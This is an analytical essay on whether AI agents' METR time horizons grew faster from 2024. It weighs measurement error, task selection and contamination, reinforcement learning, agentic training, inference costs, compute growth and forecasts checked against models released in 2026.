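How much slower growth would be depends on the size of the error, which nobody has measured. Witkin gives the example of a task that takes METR's professionals five hours and an expert one hour. Dividing Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by five, and leaving Claude 3 Opus's alone, lengthens the doubling time since March 2024 from 100 days to 158, which is still shorter than the long-run 196 days. If the comparison starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, a smaller error would erase the speed-up, since a 2.8-fold error on the longest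 tasks would be enough to bring the average doubling time back to 196 days.

Some of Witkin's own evidence suggests that the test tasks understate the speed-up. METR's staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin treats this as proof that the human times are too long, which is probably right, but the same few extra minutes inflate a short task by a much larger factor than a long one. Removing them would lower the horizons of GPT-4-era models most and make the growth since then look faster.

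Witkin also objects to how METR paid the people it timed. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, and only the fastest person on each task received the bonus for speed, so most had reason to take their time. This could easily have inflated the times, but it would change the slope of the trend only if people stretched long tasks by a larger factor than short ones.

METR responded to such complaints in its January note by arguing that even an error that grows with task length should hardly affect the doubling time, because its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000. That is true over the whole record, but not over a year or two. If METR's times for the longest tasks are double what they should be, there were 12.2 doublings between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5 instead of 13.2, and the average doubling time rises from 187 days to 202. Between o1 and Claude Opus 4.5 there were only 3.1 doublings,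 so losing one raises the doubling time from 115 days to 171, which removes most of the speed-up.

The note acknowledges this and credits METR's Tom Cunningham with observing that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could mislead METR about how much growth sped up in 2025.

### The shortage of long tasks

TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, more than twice as many as TH1. METR has human timings for only 5 of them, one fewer than in TH1, and researchers estimated the times for the rest.

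Those estimates are rough. In March 2026, METR measured their accuracy using tasks whose length it had first estimated and later measured by timing people. About 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length, compared with a factor of three for a single human timing. Errors of that size also create a bias at the top of the scale, because a six-hour task estimated at twenty hours is counted among the long tasks, while a twenty-hour task estimated at six is not. The longest tasks in the set are therefore probably shorter than METR's figures, and its horizons for the best models are probably too high.

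METR tried two corrections. The cruder one treated every task above eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%. The other, called SIMEX, adds more random error to the task lengths, records how the horizons change, and extrapolates backwards to estimate what they would be with no error. This cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR put little trust in the exact figure and could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60% for the newest models.

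The correction makes no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. Random errors in the task lengths therefore can't explain the fast growth from early 2024 to GPT-5, although a systematic error might. The growth that TH1.1 shows after GPT-5 is more doubtful, because the correction removes about two-thirds of a doubling from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, or two and a half months of progress at the four-month pace.

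AI agents occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures can raise their measured time horizons. METR's curve can fit such failures only by becoming shallower. Since no task in the set is longer than 30 hours, few data constrain the other end of the curve, and the point of 50% success moves towards longer tasks. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The effect was large only for this model, whose horizon was closest to the upper limit of the task set. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also declined to take the 12-hour figure literally and gave an interval that reaches up to 66 hours.

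### Which tasks METR chose

*How to game the METR plot* raises a further complaint, that most of the tasks that mattered in 2025 were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems, and that METR had published descriptions of them. A developer could raise its models' horizons by training on similar problems, perhaps without intending to. The post notes that OpenAI openly aimed its Codex coding models at these skills.

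The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved around 60% of tasks between one and two hours long but none between two and four hours. Those failures pulled its fitted horizon down to 59 minutes. The longer group held only six tasks, mostly hacking challenges. According to the post, Anthropic may have avoided training the model on hacking for safety reasons. If so, part of the jump from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to OpenAI's o3 seven weeks later reflects a difference in company policy. This is only a guess, but it matters because a single model makes a large difference to the slope in this part of the record.

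Training of this kind makes models better at METR's tasks, so the measured speed-up on those tasks would be real. But it would exaggerate progress on other work, and the exaggeration would have grown in the same years that growth seemed to speed up. METR accepts that this is hard to avoid, because developers can train on any kind of task that a program can score. One comment under *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini* describes a widening gap between how well models did on well-defined tasks and how well they worked in METR's own code. This is only one person's impression, but it is consistent with the concern.

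*How to game the METR plot* also suggests that the exponential trend may follow almost automatically from the logistic curve. Its author could recover the trend from each model's overall success rate, without knowing which tasks the model had solved. A METR employee replied that many other curves give the same trend, and showed one based on a straight line. Another reader pointed out that the trend depends on *when* a model solves the next task. The logistic curve contains no dates, so it can't on its own create a change of pace in 2024.

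Models may also have seen the answers. Witkin traced 35 of the task families METR took from its HCAST collection and found that 11 contained tasks with public solutions and another 10 contained tasks that were public but had no public solutions. If newer models had memorised more answers than older ones, the trend would be steeper.

In its March analysis, METR recalculated the horizons without the 34 tasks (about 15% of TH1.1) that it had published with their solutions. Most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, some up and some down, so the slope stayed about the same. The recalculation left out fewer tasks than Witkin counted, so it does not rule out memorised answers to problems that came from elsewhere.

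Claude Opus 4.6 was again the exception, with its horizon falling by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from the research-engineering problems in RE-Bench, where it did far better than Claude Opus 4.5. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR attributes the result to Claude Opus 4.6 being unusually good at optimisation problems, and says that with so few long tasks, a strength in one kind of problem can add hours to a horizon.

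## Whether reinforcement learning, agent training or longer thinking caused it

Three changes could explain faster growth in time horizons from 2024. Developers began to train models on problems with checkable answers (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), extended that training to long tasks with tools (agentic training), and let models use far more computation on each task (inference compute). Epoch AI's study dates much of this to the same few months as the speed-up, so timing alone is weak evidence for which of them mattered. The changes also overlap, because agentic training is usually a form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and both kinds of training teach models to write more before they finish, which uses more inference compute.

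### Rewarding attempts that pass a check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A common algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek published in 2024 and later used for DeepSeek-R1. GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group:

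Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, mean(r) and sd(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and Aᵢ is the attempt's "advantage".

Suppose a model tries four times to fix a bug and only the first attempt passes the test. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The first attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the others has about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the words and commands in the first attempt more likely and those in the other three less likely, in proportion to the advantages. It limits how far the probabilities can move in one update. The model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

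If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. Four attempts will include both successes and failures about 88% of the time if the model solves the problem half the time, but only about 8% of the time if it solves it 2% of the time. This training therefore works best on problems at the edge of a model's ability. It is also inefficient, because each attempt yields only one pass or fail mark. In *How well does RL scale*, Ord estimated that this training gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as pre-training does.

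If this training caused the speed-up, progress should have sped up most on work that a program can check. The evidence mostly fits. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures, which concentrate on programming and mathematics, but WeirdML, which a program also scores, showed none. Nobody has a comparable long record for work that is hard to check, so it is unclear whether progress sped up less there.

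Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a limited resource, a changing environment or no way to check an answer along the way. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to the rate expected from the task's length. But on tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 for both the cleaner and the messier tasks. If the new training had helped only with clean, checkable problems, the gap between the two groups should have widened. This is a weak test, because programs scored almost all of these tasks and no task had more than 8 of the 16 features.

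### Practice at long tasks

Agentic training applies the same idea to work that takes many actions. The model might receive a code repository with a failing test, run commands, read the error messages and edit files, and get a reward only if the test passes at the end. When a successful attempt includes a mistake and its correction, training makes the correction more likely too. A model trained only to imitate finished code gets few examples of such corrections, because people usually publish only the final version.

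Recovering from errors matters so much for time horizons because the risk of failure compounds with each step. If an agent makes a serious error on 5% of its steps and fails the task when it leaves any error uncorrected, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the chance of an uncorrected error on each step.

| Share of errors the agent corrects | Uncorrected errors per step | Steps it can complete half the time |
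|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 27 |
| 80% | 1% | 69 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 138 |
| 95% | 0.25% | 277 |

In a simple model where agents make uncorrected errors at a constant rate, halving that rate doubles the length of task they can manage. A period of intensive training in recovering from mistakes could therefore shorten the doubling time, even if agents made as many mistakes as before. Real agents don't fit this model exactly, because it implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, whereas METR found it to be a quarter to a sixth.

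METR's records of agents at work show that newer agents repeat failed actions much less often, as the failure counts for GPT-4 and o1 suggested. But Kwa and colleagues dated the start of this improvement to GPT-4o, released in May 2024, before any reasoning model. On one debugging task, a GPT-4 Turbo agent put a backslash in the wrong place and never managed to fix it, despite many attempts. The new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model either, also made a series of bad edits, but then rewrote the whole file from scratch and succeeded.

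In METR's comparison across fields, horizons on mathematics contest problems, which need no tools, grew at least as fast as those on METR's own tasks. If agentic training were the main cause, growth should have been faster on long tasks with tools than on single questions. Agentic training can't explain the growth on contest problems, although it could still explain much of the growth on software tasks.

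Scores within METR's original task set point more towards practice with tools. On the varied software tasks in HCAST, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 58% of attempts and o3 on 65%. On the seven research-engineering problems in RE-Bench, their success rates were 4% and 40%. In many of those problems, the agent has to improve a measurable result, such as a program's running time, so it can try a change, measure the effect and try again. Agentic training should help with this kind of work, but so should longer thinking, and seven problems are too few to separate the two.

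### More computation per task

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads or writes. If a problem needs more steps than fit into that computation, the model can write down intermediate results and build on them. Epoch AI noted in its reply to Ord that hard tasks often need more steps, and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to increase how many steps a model can do per token. A model that has learned to do longer tasks therefore usually needs more tokens to do them.

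Longer thinking doesn't explain the speed-up on its own, because the newer models also had to learn to use the extra tokens. Otherwise, giving an older model more tokens should have produced most of the same gains, and METR's early results contradict that. All the models Kwa and colleagues tested did better with larger token budgets, but most stopped improving long before the limit. Cost wasn't the obstacle, since more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged.

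In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord estimated how much of the gain depends on those tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that can run with different amounts of thinking. Ord assumed that Anthropic had built it from the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each of three benchmarks, the reasoning model's score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Ord used this trend to estimate what the reasoning model would score with the older model's token count. Ord attributed the difference between that estimate and the older model's score to training, and the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

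| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer answers (percentage points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier compared the older model with the reasoning model with its thinking switched off, and attributed about half of the gain to training. But even then, the reasoning model wrote about twice as much as the older one, which Ord's method corrects for.

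The percentages are easy to misread as shares of the cause. A full comparison would test both the older model and the trained model with short and long answers, but Ord had no data for the older model with long answers. If that model would have gained little from writing 30 times as much, which METR's plateaus make likely, then most of the 28 points on MATH needed both the training and the extra tokens. Calling them an inference gain describes how users pay for the improvement without explaining what made it possible. All three benchmarks also consist of single questions, so the shares could be quite different for an agent that spends hours on a software task.

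Later models show gains that longer thinking can't explain. According to *How well does RL scale*, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same scores on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond. Ord attributes this to GPT-5 having had about ten times as much reinforcement learning, although the two models probably differed in other ways too. Epoch AI's FrontierMath results are a clearer example. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems in April 2025, and by December GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Anthropic also made Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning much less wordy than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. METR's estimate of the time horizon still rose from 56 to 75 minutes, although the uncertainty intervals overlap widely.

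Another way to isolate the effect of written reasoning is to test models without it. Epoch AI reports that the difficulty of the problems models can solve in a single pass through the network, with no written steps, also seems to be growing exponentially. It also reports that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to drive this trend, which may depend on larger models. So part of the growth in ability would probably have happened without written reasoning.

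If time horizons grew more slowly for models without written reasoning than for full agents, that would show that writing and tools contribute to the agents' growth. It wouldn't show that they caused the speed-up in 2024, because GPT-4 agents could also write out their reasoning and use tools. Writing and tools could explain the speed-up only if the gap between the two growth rates widened around 2024.

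### What the extra thinking costs

The dispute between Toby Ord and Ryan Greenblatt began with the cost of long thinking. Developers pay for training once, but inference costs money every time a model does a task. If horizons grew mainly because of rising spending on inference, the trend would stop being useful once an agent cost more than a person.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord divided the cost of a task by the time a human takes to do it, to get an hourly rate comparable with wages. The data came from a METR chart that shows how each agent's time horizon rises with the money it may spend per task.

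| Worker | Point on the chart | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | Cheapest rate | $120 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cheapest rate | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Cheapest rate | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Cheapest rate | $40 |
| o3 | Tasks at its full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

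By these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour one, about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. Agents with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that there was "moderate evidence" of exponentially rising hourly costs, and that unsustainable growth in inference compute accounted for part of METR's trend. He acknowledged that the OpenAI prices were a weak point because METR had estimated them from the price of o1. The true costs could be several times lower.

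Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, replied that an agent can cost more because it is doing a bigger job, just as a person charges more for a day's work than for an hour's, or because its cost has risen relative to what a person would charge for the same job. Only the second kind of increase brings AI closer to costing as much as human labour. If a new model can do tasks twice as long at twice the cost, its cost per hour of equivalent human work stays the same, and developers can repeat the gain.

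Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the repeatable kind, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He gave no measured costs, and his charts use invented numbers to illustrate the idea. But he guessed that in some fields where answers are easy to check, an agent past its efficient range might need eight times the computation to double its time horizon.

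In the discussion that followed, Ord pointed out that more reinforcement learning had not made OpenAI's models better at every budget. On another METR chart, o1 did better than o3 and GPT-5 when all three had few tokens. Greenblatt answered that METR's curves don't show the best an agent can do with a given budget. METR gave each agent a large budget and then calculated what it would have achieved if stopped earlier. An agent that plans to submit its answer at the end looks useless if stopped halfway, and GPT-5 often worked this way. Ord agreed this was a good point.

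The same feature of the chart also inflates the hourly rates. The horizontal axis shows the spending limit for each task, and an agent spends less than the limit on most tasks. An agent's fitted horizon reaches two hours partly because it succeeds on some tasks of four hours or more, so the limit must be high enough to cover those long tasks. Dividing that limit by two hours treats the cost of a long task as the cost of a two-hour one.

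METR's records of the tokens used in each run allow a more direct calculation of cost. At market prices, a successful attempt by GPT-5 at a one-to-two-hour task cost a median of $1.29. Across successive frontier models, a successful attempt at a task near the model's own horizon cost roughly 3% of what a human would charge, with no upward trend. Capping spending at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost left the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. These costs are estimates too, because the records don't separate input tokens from output tokens, which have different prices. Successful attempts also tend to be the cheaper ones.

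Greenblatt therefore has the stronger case on whether rising costs relative to human labour drove the speed-up. Longer thinking could still have contributed, because falling prices per token mean that the same share of a human wage buys more thinking each year, and agents use more tokens in total as tasks get longer. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls five- to tenfold a year. In February 2026, Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that METR's horizons might keep rising partly because of greater spending on inference.

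### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the timing

The speed-up began before OpenAI sold a model trained to think at length. Ho and colleagues placed the break in the trend in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, although a date estimated from noisy data could be some months off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in that period, is more specific evidence because it reached fairly long horizons without being a reasoning model. The SWE-bench Verified horizons in the table are based on estimates of how long its programming issues take a person.

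| Model | Released | Reasoning model | Horizon in TH1 (minutes) | Horizon in TH1.1 (minutes) | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 18 | 11 | 6 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | – | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | No | 29 | 20 | 17 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 39 | 38 | 51 |

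The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet's time horizon matched o1-preview's in TH1.1 and was 26% shorter than o1's in TH1, at 29 minutes against 39. Each estimate had an error of about a factor of two, so METR could not have told those two horizons apart with any confidence. But o1's horizon was almost twice as long as Sonnet's in TH1.1 and three times as long on SWE-bench Verified.

Some of these differences come from the testing. The special scaffold for o1 compared several actions at each step, which used inference compute beyond the model's own thinking. METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time adapting its setup to o1, and about as long on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made at most minor changes for other models. METR (2026) had to measure o1-preview on the new tasks with its old testing software because OpenAI was withdrawing the model.

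Non-reasoning models also improved quickly. From Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, horizons doubled about every 107 days in TH1 and every 100 days in TH1.1. Anthropic therefore reached at least the four-month pace without long thinking. However, this result depends on starting from Claude 3 Opus, which was weak. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet, horizons doubled every 200 days in TH1 and every 142 days in TH1.1, so growth in the older task set was no faster than the long-run trend.

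If the speed-up really began in spring 2024, long thinking therefore can't have started it. The case for agentic training is weaker, because it relies partly on ruling out other causes. The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered from its mistakes, and it succeeded on 11% of attempts at the RE-Bench problems, compared with 7% for o1 and 2% for o1-preview. Agentic training should produce this pattern, but so could better pre-training data or more ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good work. Anthropic has not published enough about the model's training to rule these out.

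Results from the reasoning models of 2024 suggest that thinking and acting were separate skills at first. o1 used tools poorly but scored 54% on HCAST, against 46% for the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so thinking at length helped despite this weakness. Later models such as o3 combined both skills. The speed-up could have had one cause in mid-2024 and another in 2025, in which case even perfect data would not reveal a single cause.

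### Growth in total compute

A rival explanation needs no new training method. Developers have used more computation every year, and horizons may simply have followed. Whitfill and colleagues built a model of this link, from which they derived the proportional relationship between horizon growth and compute growth. It starts from two equations:

h = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here F is a function, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and E is the compute researchers use for experiments. If A doubles, a developer gets the same result with half the training compute. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

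When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, the growth of A settles at λ/β times that rate. If a 1% rise in A × C lengthens the horizon by γ per cent, and training and experiments each keep a constant share of total research compute, then

growth rate of h = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

The factor γ(1 + λ/β) is the constant c in the relationship. Whitfill and colleagues estimated that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. Compute also grew about 3.5-fold a year, so A × C grew about twelvefold. Horizons that double every seven months grow 3.3-fold a year, which makes γ about 0.5. On this rough estimate, quadrupling compute with the same algorithms would double the horizon.

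In a test on Llama and Qwen models of different sizes, a single value of γ explained 91% of the variation in log horizon that remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. This rose to 95% after a correction for small models trained on unusually large amounts of text. The test supports a steady link between training compute and horizons, but it compares model sizes rather than years, so it provides no evidence about 2024.

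In the model, research compute would have to grow 1.75 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, or about ninefold a year instead of 3.5-fold, to shorten the doubling time from seven months to four with γ, λ and β unchanged. Whitfill and colleagues' estimates of OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, which come from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, follow a roughly straight line on a logarithmic plot. Compute growth can therefore explain the years of exponential growth in horizons, but not the speed-up.

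The model also leaves out inference compute and assumes that developers don't shift compute between uses. Reasoning models changed both the use of inference compute and the way developers divide compute. If those changes raised c, the compute explanation would still depend on one of the other three explanations to account for the change of pace.

### An experiment that could separate them

No comparison used by METR, Epoch AI, Ord or Greenblatt isolates a single factor. Ord's comparison at equal token counts comes closest, but it depends on an assumption about which model Anthropic started from, and its estimate of the gain from training includes the effect of any other changes between the two models. Comparisons between METR's horizons isolate factors less well, because each new model has new pre-training, new reinforcement learning and often a new scaffold. METR also gave o3 a limit of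 16 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2 million for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though it didn't expect a higher limit to have helped the older model much.

A proper experiment would start from one pre-trained model and make at least three versions, each with the same amount of further training compute: one trained only on examples, one trained with reinforcement learning on single questions with checkable answers, and one trained the same way on long tasks with tools. Researchers would then run every version with the same scaffold and several token limits, telling the agent its limit in advance so it could plan. The tasks would have to differ from those used in training and include some that can't be checked automatically. If the version trained only on examples caught up when it had enough tokens, longer thinking would be the main cause. If the version trained on long tasks stayed ahead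 at every limit, the main cause would be agent training.

One such experiment would measure how much each factor raises a horizon, but the speed-up is a change in how fast horizons grow. To explain it, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with starting models from 2023, 2024 and 2025, and check whether each factor's contribution grew fast enough to account for the change. They would also need many more long tasks than METR has used, since effects smaller than one doubling could be indistinguishable from measurement error.

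Ord noted that the leading companies could easily do the basic comparison, because they have both the starting models and the trained ones. Outsiders could do some of it with open models. For example, DeepSeek has released both R1 and its base model, and R1's reinforcement learning was relatively cheap. But R1 learned mainly from single questions, so comparing the two models would test the combined effect of reasoning training and longer thinking, without testing the effect of practice at long tasks.

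## Whether the faster rate lasted beyond the models that suggested it

METR suggested a speed-up in March 2025, before any of the 2026 models existed, so those models' time horizons are new data for testing the claim. Some forecasters had also recorded their predictions.

In late 2025, about a dozen METR staff answered an informal poll on the 50% time horizon that the best model would reach by the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32, so their median was a little above 20 hours. METR's longest published horizon was then 2 hours 42 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At one doubling every seven months, it would have grown to only about 10 hours, so the staff were already expecting faster growth. They also gave a roughly 40% chance that the question would have no clear answer, because METR might not have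 tasks long enough to measure such a horizon.

Ajeya Cotra's median forecast in January 2026 was similar, at 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was about 15 hours, as she recalled in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

### The last results on the old tasks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours (5.3 to 66), which implies a doubling time of about two months between the two models. METR later corrected the estimate to 7 hours 38 minutes. With that figure and no change to Opus 4.5's estimate, the doubling time is nearly five months.

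Cotra looked at individual tasks instead. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a human more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. By March she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of 24-hour tasks in December, and she raised her guess for the time horizon at the end of the year to over 100 hours.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter already called TH1.1 "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a warning about measurements above 16 hours to its chart. The highest estimate in the TH1.1 data is 17.4 hours, for a model released in April 2026 that must be Mythos. This figure appears in *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will build software instead of buying it. The TH1.1 data include no estimates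 for later models such as Claude Opus 4.7.

METR's estimate of 17.4 hours for Mythos is shaky, but it is still useful for measuring growth over a full year. OpenAI's o3, the first model to stand out above the old trend, came out in April 2025 with a TH1.1 horizon of 121 minutes. Growth from 121 minutes to 17.4 hours in twelve months is 3.1 doublings, or one every 3.9 months. That is faster than the rate from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, which was one doubling every 158 days (5.2 months). But if METR overestimated Mythos's horizon by a factor of two, the doubling time since o3 becomes 5.7 months, not far from the old rate.

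The apparent stall in 80% horizons between o3 and GPT-5 was brief. These horizons, which rest on more data, rose from 20 minutes for o3 to 3.1 hours for the April 2026 model, or one doubling every 3.7 months. The o3 figure comes from TH1, and the move to TH1.1 raised o3's 50% horizon by 29%. If its 80% horizon rose by the same proportion, the doubling time would be 4.2 months.

### An old trend line against new models

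Malo and colleagues also fitted a trend line to the frontier models of 2023 and 2024 in TH1.1 and compared it with the eight frontier models that followed. All eight had longer horizons than the line predicted, and the median horizon was 3.6 times the prediction.

The difficulty of this test depends on which models are used to draw the trend line. A line through METR's 2024 frontier models gives a doubling time of about 88 days. Including the 2023 models lengthens it to about 182 days, because time horizons were flat for a period after GPT-4. The table compares both lines with some of the later models.

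| Model | Released | Measured horizon (hours) | Predicted from 2023–2024 models (hours) | Predicted from 2024 models only (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 | 1.8 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 27 |

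The slower line predicts too short a horizon for every model. A one-time jump would leave all later models above the line by the same factor. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, the factor stayed almost constant, between 3.4 and 3.9. It rose only with the two models of 2026, to 6.5 and 7.5. On these tasks, the evidence against a one-time jump therefore comes mostly from the two horizons that METR trusts least. With the corrected figure, Claude Opus 4.6's factor would be only 4.2.

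The steeper line, which extends the growth of 2024 alone, overestimates time horizons in late 2025 and 2026. The 88-day doubling was therefore probably a temporary burst after a flat period. Growth since then has been slower, but still much faster than doubling every seven months.

Malo and colleagues also resampled the models, which METR's confidence intervals keep fixed. For frontier models since 2023, excluding those with time horizons above 16 hours, they found a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days, entirely below METR's long-run figure of 196. In January, METR had calculated 131 days from the same starting year, so the extra months of releases hardly changed the estimate. However, the interval doesn't account for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Because the line starts in 2023, it is also equally consistent with horizons having doubled every 130 days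 before reasoning models appeared.

### The harder task set

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's first results with TH2 on 20 November 2026. They reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the best horizon had been about one hour.

Those two horizons are 20 months apart. In that time, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 7 hours if it doubled every seven months, and to 32 hours if it doubled every four. The measured 27 hours is much closer to the four-month projection. Growing from one hour to 27 takes 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months.

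At METR's 3.6 months per doubling, one hour would have become 47 hours. The two figures differ partly because a fitted line doesn't have to pass through the first and last points. The result also depends on when the best model was released. If it came out in September instead of November, the same growth gives 3.8 months per doubling. A fitted line also averages over its whole period, so a slowdown in the last few months of 2026 would barely affect it.

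The larger uncertainty is that METR used different tasks when it measured the starting point. If TH2 gives a model twice the horizon that TH1.1 would have given it, the comparable horizon for November 2026 is 13.5 hours and the doubling time is 5.3 months. If TH2 gives half the horizon, the doubling time is 3.5 months. For the doubling time to return to seven months, TH2 would have to lengthen horizons 3.7-fold. A difference that large is unlikely but possible. The largest change METR published for any model when it moved from TH1 to TH1.1 was 2.4-fold, but TH1.1 kept most of the old tasks, and the new ones in TH2 are longer and more open-ended.

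A comparison with Claude Opus 4.5 is less favourable to a lasting speed-up. Its horizon was 5.3 hours in November 2025, so a frontier of 27 hours a year later means one doubling every 5.1 months. A boost that faded during 2026 would also have led to 27 hours, while a lasting four-month doubling would have led to 43 and a single steady trend to 12. Because the horizons have errors of about a factor of two, 27 hours can't distinguish a faded boost from a lasting one, though it is rather high for a steady trend. METR's fitted rate is a better estimate of the growth rate, and it counts against what *METR Time Horizons* predicted, that growth would begin to slow in 2026. The post's prediction for 2027 can't be tested yet.

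Most of the forecasts did well on this scale. METR's staff had thought the frontier would probably pass 16 hours but not 32, and by November it had passed only the first. Cotra's January median of 24 hours was close. Her revised guess of over 100 hours was far too high, unless TH2 understates what agents could do on tasks like those in TH1.1, which she had in mind. She had expected her colleagues to struggle to write new tasks of that kind that could measure such long horizons.

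Cotra also doubted that horizons of several weeks would mean the same thing as horizons of a few hours. A month-long project can usually be split between people in a way that debugging one failing test can't, and a year of work may be little more than many shorter jobs with some coordination. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. Horizons could then rise very fast without a matching rise in underlying ability, and a short doubling time would be weaker evidence that models were improving faster. She thought dividing up projects would probably not work fully, since keeping a whole project in mind still helps. One of her colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, which would reduce the measurement problem.

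### A second acceleration

Fast growth in 2026 could also have a new cause. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

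That baseline is the period of the speed-up that began in 2024, so if METR is right, the doubling is a further acceleration.

The public part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Since October 2025, AECI has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. For models from all developers together, METR found growth at 1.4 times the earlier rate. METR suggested that the difference may arise because earlier Anthropic models were better than their scores indicated, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

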